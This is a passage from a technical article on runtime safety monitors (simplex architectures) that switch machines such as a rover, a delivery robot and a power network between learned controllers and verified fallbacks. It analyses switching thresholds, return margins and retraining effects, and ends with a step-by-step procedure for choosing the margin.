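If the switch to the fallback takes effect late, the monitor has to switch earlier. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover covers 8 cm in one control period. If the fallback's braking command reached the wheels one period late, the forward threshold at full speed would have to rise from 0.41 to 0.49 metres. Raising only the return threshold would delay the next dangerous approach without making it safer. The return threshold would also have to rise, from 0.81 to 0.89 metres, to keep the rover's five guaranteed steps, but only because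 the forward threshold had moved.

### Model errors and disturbances

Both halves of the induction rely on a model. The forward test uses it to predict the next state, and the definition of the recoverable region uses it to predict what the fallback can do.

The forward test needs only a bound on the model's error. If the true rate of change of h can differ from the model's by up to e, then h can fall below its predicted value by up to e times the control period, so the monitor must subtract this amount too. The extended version of Damare and colleagues' design works with approximate models with an error bound. In the original paper, they compared their model with a more detailed simulator over 100 runs under the fallback. In the simplest configuration, the voltages differed by at most 0.08%, while the forward switch happened on average 0.46% below the limit. This suggests, but doesn't prove,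 that the margin was large enough to cover the model's error.

An error about the fallback is more serious because it makes the recoverable region itself wrong. Suppose a wet floor reduces the rover's braking rate from 1.6 to 1.2 m/s². From full speed, the rover then needs 27 cm to stop instead of 20, so it could end up 14 cm from an obstacle, although its designers require 20. The 40 cm return margin makes no difference, because the learned controller can cross it in half a second and reach the same forward threshold. The designers have to recompute the recoverable region for the weaker brakes, which moves the forward threshold out to 0.48 metres.

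A strong enough disturbance can leave no region in which the fallback is safe. Neither threshold can then keep the machine safe, so it needs a better fallback or stronger actuators. Wintz and Sanfelice leave disturbances to future work.

### A region estimated from samples

For complicated machines, designers often estimate the recoverable region from simulations. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* uses linear programming to compute a barrier function from randomly sampled states. The resulting safety guarantee does not cover every state, and it comes with an error probability and a confidence level.

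If a designer fixes a region in advance and 100,000 independent random states from it all pass a test, then with 99.9999% confidence at most 0.014% of the region would fail. This percentage applies to states drawn at random, but a machine does not visit states at random. A learned controller that works close to the boundary keeps returning to the part of the region where the estimate is most likely to be wrong. The induction fails at the first state the monitor wrongly counts as recoverable.

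A wider return margin ensures that the learned controller starts well inside the estimated region, but the next forward switch still happens at the estimated edge. To protect against errors in the estimated edge, the designer has to move the forward switch inwards. Even a large sample may miss important situations. For example, the delivery robot strayed further from its path on sharp turns than in any of the simulated runs from its operating region.

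### Fewer visits to the boundary

A return margin can still improve safety indirectly by reducing how often the machine needs the fallback. In the proof this adds no safety, because every forward switch succeeds. In practice, each forward switch may have a small chance of failing because of a gust, a sensor error or worn brakes.

On the straight track, the single threshold causes five forward switches every 13 steps, and the 40 cm return threshold causes one. At ten steps per second, that is about 13,800 and 2,800 forward switches per hour. If one in 10,000 failed, independently of the others, the machine would average 1.4 failures per hour with the single threshold and 0.28 with the 40 cm return threshold. Moving the forward switch inwards would reduce the chance of failure at each switch, while the return threshold reduces the number of switches, so the two measures work well together.

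A wide return margin loses its advantage if the fallback is the less reliable controller. In Luo and colleagues' driving simulator, the fallback failed every run on one of the four tracks, and a wide margin would have kept the car under that controller for longer.

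## What cautious switching costs and how wide the margin should be

Once the monitor tests every command from the learned controller, the width of the return margin mainly affects performance. A cautious monitor can lose performance by switching to the fallback earlier than necessary, or by keeping the fallback in control after the learned controller could safely resume. Designers should measure these two losses separately because they have different remedies. The monitor switches to the fallback too early when it estimates the recoverable region or the machine's next state too cautiously, and narrowing the return margin does not correct this. The delay in returning control to the learned controller comes from the margin or the timer.

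### When a wider gap costs time and when it does not

Suppose the learned controller always heads for the boundary at speed v₁, the fallback moves the machine away at speed v₀, and the two thresholds are a distance G apart. In each cycle, the learned controller is in charge for a time G/v₁ and the fallback for G/v₀. The learned controller's share of the time is therefore

(G/v₁) / (G/v₁ + G/v₀) = v₀/(v₀ + v₁).

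The gap cancels out of the share, which is 5/(5 + 8), or 38%, on the straight track described earlier. A fallback that moved at 10 cm per step instead of 5 would raise the share to 56%.

The result is different when the learned controller works well inside the region and the machine reaches the boundary only when a gust pushes it there. After each gust, the fallback must carry the machine across the whole gap, which takes G/v₀. The table compares the two cases at the speeds of the straight track. It ignores the small overshoot at each threshold, and the last column assumes one gust every 500 steps.

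| Gap (cm) | Always heads for the boundary: learned share | Always heads for the boundary: switches per 1,000 steps | Occasional gusts: fallback steps per gust | Occasional gusts: time under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38% | 385 | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 32 | 38% | 192 | 6.4 | 1.3% |
| 64 | 38% | 96 | 12.8 | 2.6% |
| 128 | 38% | 48 | 25.6 | 5.1% |

Doubling the gap halves the number of switches for the controller that always heads for the boundary, without losing any time. For the controller disturbed only by gusts, it doubles the lost time and prevents no switches, because each gust still causes one switch in each direction. Most real controllers probably fall between these two cases.

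Even when a wide gap adds no time, it makes the machine wander further. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes this trade-off for thermostats, where a narrower gap keeps the temperature steadier but switches the equipment more often and wears it out. In steam plants, pressure settings that are too close together can make a burner cycle so often that it fails early. But with a wide gap, a drone inspecting a wall spends much of its time too far away to inspect it.

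The calculation also assumes the fallback moves at a constant speed, but many fallbacks slow as they approach their resting point. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor returns control when the safety value reaches 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the upright position. If the fallback removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance every second, the pendulum takes as long to get from 0.9 to 0.99 as from 0 to 0.9. Raising the return threshold to 0.99 would therefore double the wait for a pendulum starting at 0, and the pendulum would never reach exactly 1.

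### Returning control in a power network

Damare and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in their simulated power network. In the dummy-controller test described earlier, the forward switch came only about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation. The loss from switching early is less than that, because even a perfect monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent the violation.

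Measuring the return was harder because the neural network caused no forward switches in 100 ordinary runs of each of three configurations. The team therefore had to provoke them with the attacks described earlier, which slightly change the network's input. The attacks worked from only 8, 6 and 5 of the 100,000 starting states in the three configurations. The table shows the average time the fallback stayed in control after an attack.

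| Configuration | Attack states | Fallback steps, m = 2 | Fallback steps, m = 3 | Fallback steps, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 8 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Solar panels and diesel generator, off the grid | 6 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| The same with a battery | 5 | 8 | 14 | 19 |

Each increase of m by one added four to six steps under the fallback, so the time spent there grew roughly in proportion to the margin, as G/v₀ predicts. Extrapolating to m = 1 gives two or three steps, but the team did not test that value or a monitor without a margin.

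The performance loss was tiny in every case. Nineteen steps last 61 milliseconds, or 0.6% of a ten-second run. The fallback is also not much worse than the network. In the first configuration, it took an average of 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage within one volt of its target, compared with 68 for the network. A designer of this system could choose m = 4 with no noticeable loss in performance.

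Setting m = 4 may not have reduced switching. In a later experiment with the same attacks, the fallback acted for totals of 56, 88 and 128 steps in the first configuration. These are exactly eight times 7, 11 and 16, and the totals for the other two configurations match in the same way. Each attack therefore probably led to a single stay under the fallback, even at m = 2, which would have left no repeated switches for a wider margin to prevent.

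### How retraining confuses the comparison

The later experiment tested whether the network could learn from the attacks. Damare and colleagues started the machine in the first attack state, retrained the network while the fallback was in control, and repeated this from each subsequent attack state with the updated network. They then ran the retrained network from all the attack states again. It handled all of them safely with m = 3 and m = 4, but with m = 2 it still failed from some states in each configuration.

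The apparent benefit of a wider margin may come from extra training, because the network learns only while the fallback is in control and a wider margin keeps the fallback in control for longer. The three networks that still failed had trained for 40, 42 and 56 steps, while the six that passed had trained for 70 to 128. The number of training steps alone could therefore explain every result.

A fair test would give the network the same number of updates for every m, for example by continuing to train it on stored data after a short stay under the fallback. It would also use new attack states, because this experiment tested each network on the states it had just trained on.

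Time under the fallback can also improve the network, but only if the network retrains during it. When started from ordinary states, the network in the first configuration settled the voltage in 60 milliseconds after retraining, down from 68. A designer who retrains the network may therefore accept a wider margin than the lost time alone would justify, although training on stored data might improve the network as much without the wait.

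### The rover, the pendulum and the artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues also retrained the network whenever the fallback was in control, so their experiments have the same problem on a larger scale. The margins were m = 5 for the rover and T = 10 simulated steps for the pendulum and the artificial pancreas.

| Machine | Runs | Runs with a forward switch | Total fallback steps | Fallback steps per affected run |
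|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 10,000 | 456 | 70,974 | 156 |
| Pendulum | 2,000 | 28 | 4,477 | 160 |
| Artificial pancreas | 10,000 | 250 | not given | – |

The artificial pancreas used the fallback only in the first 400 of 10,000 runs. The paper reports 61 updates to the pancreas's network, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining, since the design updates the network at every step under the fallback.

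The rover's 156 steps are surprising, because the manoeuvre should take about 15 steps plus the turn. After a forward switch at full speed, the rover needs about 5 steps to brake. If it then turns round and drives straight away from the obstacle at full speed, it needs about 10 more to reach its return distance of 0.81 metres. The 0.4-metre margin accounts for only 5 of these 15 steps.

Phan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They counted affected runs rather than switches, so some runs may have included several forward switches. The fallback's random choice of direction may also have added time, because finding a place at least 0.81 metres from all 12 obstacles could take many attempts. If that is the reason, G/v₀ badly underestimates the time the margin adds, because a slightly shorter return distance could let the learned controller resume in many more places.

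The pendulum's long stays in fallback probably have another cause: the fallback stays in control until retraining has corrected the network enough to pass the ten-step simulation.

Overall, the machines spent a moderate amount of time under the fallback. The rover's test runs averaged about 140 steps, so the fallback was in control for roughly 5% of the time across all 10,000 runs. Some of that time was also useful for retraining the rover's network. Before retraining, the network on its own triggered the forward-switch condition in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it triggered the condition in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training, without the fallback, reduced the number of triggers only to 78.

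Phan and colleagues say that their results were not very sensitive to the exact value of T or ε, the margin in their distance rule, and that acceptable values are therefore easy to choose. They give no results for other values.

Retraining may have made T easy to choose. When the pendulum's original network acted alone, it triggered the forward-switch condition in 976 of 1,000 test runs. With retraining, only 28 of 2,000 runs had a forward switch, and only one of those was in the second half. After a few early corrections, T could rarely affect the outcome. A network with fixed weights would keep meeting the same situations, so the choice of T could matter much more.

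### The delivery robot's lost speed

In their 2025 path-tracking experiment, Jäger and colleagues used a network with fixed weights and kept the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each forward switch. They simulated 30 runs of each controller on a square track with sharp corners. They also tested a second network whose training they had deliberately cut short.

| Controller on the square track | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance from the path (m) | Largest distance (m) |
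|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.490 | 0.164 | 0.539 |
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 | 0.305 | 1.375 |
| Both, with switching | 0.492 | 0.182 | 0.708 |
| Under-trained controller alone | 0.805 | 1.092 | 2.753 |
| Both, with switching, under-trained | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.936 |

With switching, the robot kept less than 1% of the learned controller's speed advantage and strayed further from the path than it did under the fallback alone, so on this track it would have done just as well without the learned controller.

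The timer explains much of this. At 0.49 m/s, the robot covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the straights between the corners are 7.5 or 10 metres long. If a corner triggers a forward switch, the fallback drives most of the next straight, where the learned controller would have been safe. The learned controller drives at most the last 1.4 to 3.9 metres before another corner. Jäger and colleagues also blame their cautious estimate of the recoverable region, which makes the monitor switch to the fallback too early. They did not test the timer and the region separately, so the experiment cannot show which had the larger effect.

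On a gently curving track, the same rules barely slowed the robot. It averaged 0.543 m/s with switching, compared with 0.544 for the learned controller alone and 0.498 for the fallback. The team concludes that the monitor did not need to intervene there. A timer slows the robot much only where forward switches are frequent.

The speed of 0.730 m/s is also an unfair target, because the learned controller went well outside the one-metre limit to reach it. A better comparison is regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller that slows down in bends. On the square track it averaged 0.949 m/s and stayed within 0.734 metres of the path, so the robot could have driven almost twice as fast within the limit. The fallback was a simpler version of the same method, which the team had capped at 0.5 m/s. A faster fallback might have gained more speed than any change to the return rule, though the team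 would have had to recalculate its recoverable region.

Cutting the forward margin lets the learned controller drive for longer, but the largest distances the robot strayed from its path show the risk of cutting it too far. In the simulations used to design the monitor, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres after the fallback took over inside the region, so about 32 centimetres of the one-metre limit seemed to be spare. With the under-trained network, it reached 0.936 metres, which used up 80% of the spare distance. Even with the fully trained network, it went slightly beyond the predicted 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulations had not covered.

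### Replacing the timer with a region

In their 2026 follow-up, Jäger and colleagues dropped the timer. Their new monitor returns control to the learned controller once the robot's position and heading are inside an ellipsoid around the path, where the fallback provably brings the robot closer. A ratio α shrinks the ellipsoid further, so a smaller α means a wider margin.

They compared α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in simulation, replacing the learned controller with a copy of the fallback that had injected faults. They found no systematic effect on how well the robot followed its path. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' remark, and here there was no retraining. However, the ellipsoid lies well inside the forward boundary even at α = 1, so every version had a margin. The team also did not report how many switches occurred at each α.

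The forward switch mattered much more. When the monitor predicted only one step ahead, the simulated robot strayed up to 3.3 metres from the path, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. When the monitor predicted 15 steps ahead, the robot stayed within half a metre of the path for every α. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, so it sometimes intervened unnecessarily.

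On a real test track, the new monitor protected a network trained to imitate a human driver. It intervened about once per run, and the longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds. The old timer would have kept the fallback in control twelve times as long. The robot and its fallback were also faster than in the earlier experiment, so the return rule accounts for only part of the improvement. Jäger and colleagues now ask whether the extra hysteresis is needed at all, since a large recoverable region may prevent chattering by itself.

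Using two fallbacks with different strengths also reduced the loss from early forward switches. The monitor lets the learned controller continue if either fallback could still recover the robot. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when the monitor used only one of the fallbacks.

### Proving more states safe during operation

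A monitor can also reduce early switching by enlarging the known part of the recoverable region while the machine runs. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that relies only on proofs about the fallback. Optimised switches, such as those of Miller and colleagues, can also raise utilisation, but they may rely on the learned controller behaving well.

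Their monitor starts with a small region that engineers have proved safe in advance. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave this region, the monitor does the following:

1. It predicts the states that the command would lead to and adds a small neighbourhood around them.
2. It computes every state the machine could reach from there under the fallback.
3. If none of these states is unsafe, and they all end up in the known region or in a new region that the fallback never leaves, the monitor adds them to the known region and lets the learned controller act.
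4. If the proof fails, the monitor can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region. If it finds one, it adds the sequence to the fallback as a patch.
5. If that fails too, the fallback takes over.

In a small example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. The learned controller's objective is to maximize x, and it proposes a move to 4. The monitor proves that the fallback can return from 4, so the region grows. From 6, the original fallback would let x rise past 8, so the proof fails. The monitor then finds that two "down" commands in a row bring x back to 4, and adds them to the fallback. A second patch extends the region to 8, the upper safety limit.

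The method does proofs only for the situations the learned controller reaches. Maderbacher and colleagues tested it with a simulated racing car on models of two Formula 1 tracks. Their fallback steered to the centre of the track and stopped. In place of a learned controller, they used a conventional one that followed waypoints. The first lap needed many proofs, and later laps settled at around 40 each.

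The size of the neighbourhood in the first step matters. The table covers 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control periods, starting with no known region.

| Size of the neighbourhood | Times the monitor used the fallback | Successful extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A proof for a larger neighbourhood covers more states, but it is more likely to fail because all of them have to be safe. The smallest neighbourhood therefore used the fallback least and needed the most computation.

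A proof took up to a second on a desktop computer, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary switching decision. A car cannot wait that long for a command, so the team suggests that on slower hardware the fallback should take over while the proof runs in the background, letting the learned controller benefit on its next visit. Patches take much longer to compute. Ten simulated laps with patching took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so the team recommends patching in a simulator before deployment.

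Proving more states safe does not by itself prevent chattering. In another test, a controller kept pouring water into a pair of connected tanks. The monitor extended the safe region a few times until the tanks were nearly full, then switched rapidly between the two controllers. Extending the region had only moved its boundary to the point where the tanks would overflow. A controller that always heads for the boundary still reaches it, and still runs for v₀/(v₀ + v₁) of the time.

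The method works well with a return margin. Suppose that on the straight track a new proof moves the boundary outwards by 30 cm. The learned controller can now regain control 40 cm from the new boundary, which is only 10 cm from the old one. The machine is still fully protected against chattering, and it can resume work in places where it previously could not. Maderbacher and colleagues don't use a margin, but they propose, as future work, using a measure of how comfortably the machine meets its safety requirements to tune the return.

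### Choosing m

Phan's team and Damare's team both introduced the margin to prevent frequent switching, but neither counted switches with and without it. Phan's team ran the rover with returns enabled and retraining disabled, but published the results only as a video of selected runs. A designer therefore cannot look up a good value of m and has to find one for each machine. The following procedure uses the rover as an example.

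1. **Fix the forward switch first.** It has to allow for model error, sensor error and delay, and the monitor has to test every learned command. If the machine gets too close to the limit, the designer should move this switch and leave m alone.

2. **Calculate the smallest useful m.** Start with the shortest acceptable time between switches, which may depend on wear or on how long the controllers take to settle. If the rover needs 0.3 seconds, that is three control periods. Then add twice the sensor error. With an error of 4 cm either way, this comes to 8 cm, the distance the rover covers in one period at full speed, so m should be at least 4.

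3. **Calculate the largest m that the machine can use.** The rover's return distance is 0.41 + 0.08·m metres. Its sensors have a range of 2 metres, which allows m up to 19. But in a corridor with 0.65 metres of free space on each side, even m = 3 only just fits.

4. **Resolve any conflict between the two limits.** In the corridor, the rover needs m = 4 and can use at most 3. The designer could take the rover's actual speed into account, simulate the network before a return, or use a better fallback. Another option is to vary the margin from place to place. Eslami and Yu note that this can reduce unnecessary switching, while the narrowest gap still guarantees a minimum time between switches.

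5. **Compare several values with a fixed network.** Run the machine in simulation without a margin and with several values of m, using the same starting states and disturbances each time. Record the number of forward switches, the time under the fallback and how well the machine does its job. Include the fallback on its own, because the delivery robot shows that switching can be no better.

6. **Look at how the number of switches changes.** If 1,000 runs produced 400 forward switches without a margin, 150 at m = 4, 110 at m = 6 and 108 at m = 12, the designer should choose 6, because a wider margin would only add time under the fallback. If the number instead keeps halving whenever the gap doubles, the learned controller is heading for the boundary every time. The designer can then widen the margin until the wear is acceptable, but only a better controller will end the cycle.

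7. **Turn on retraining last.** Give the network the same number of updates for each m, and test it on situations it has not trained on. Repeat the comparison after any large change to the network, since a margin that suited the old one may keep a better one waiting for no reason.
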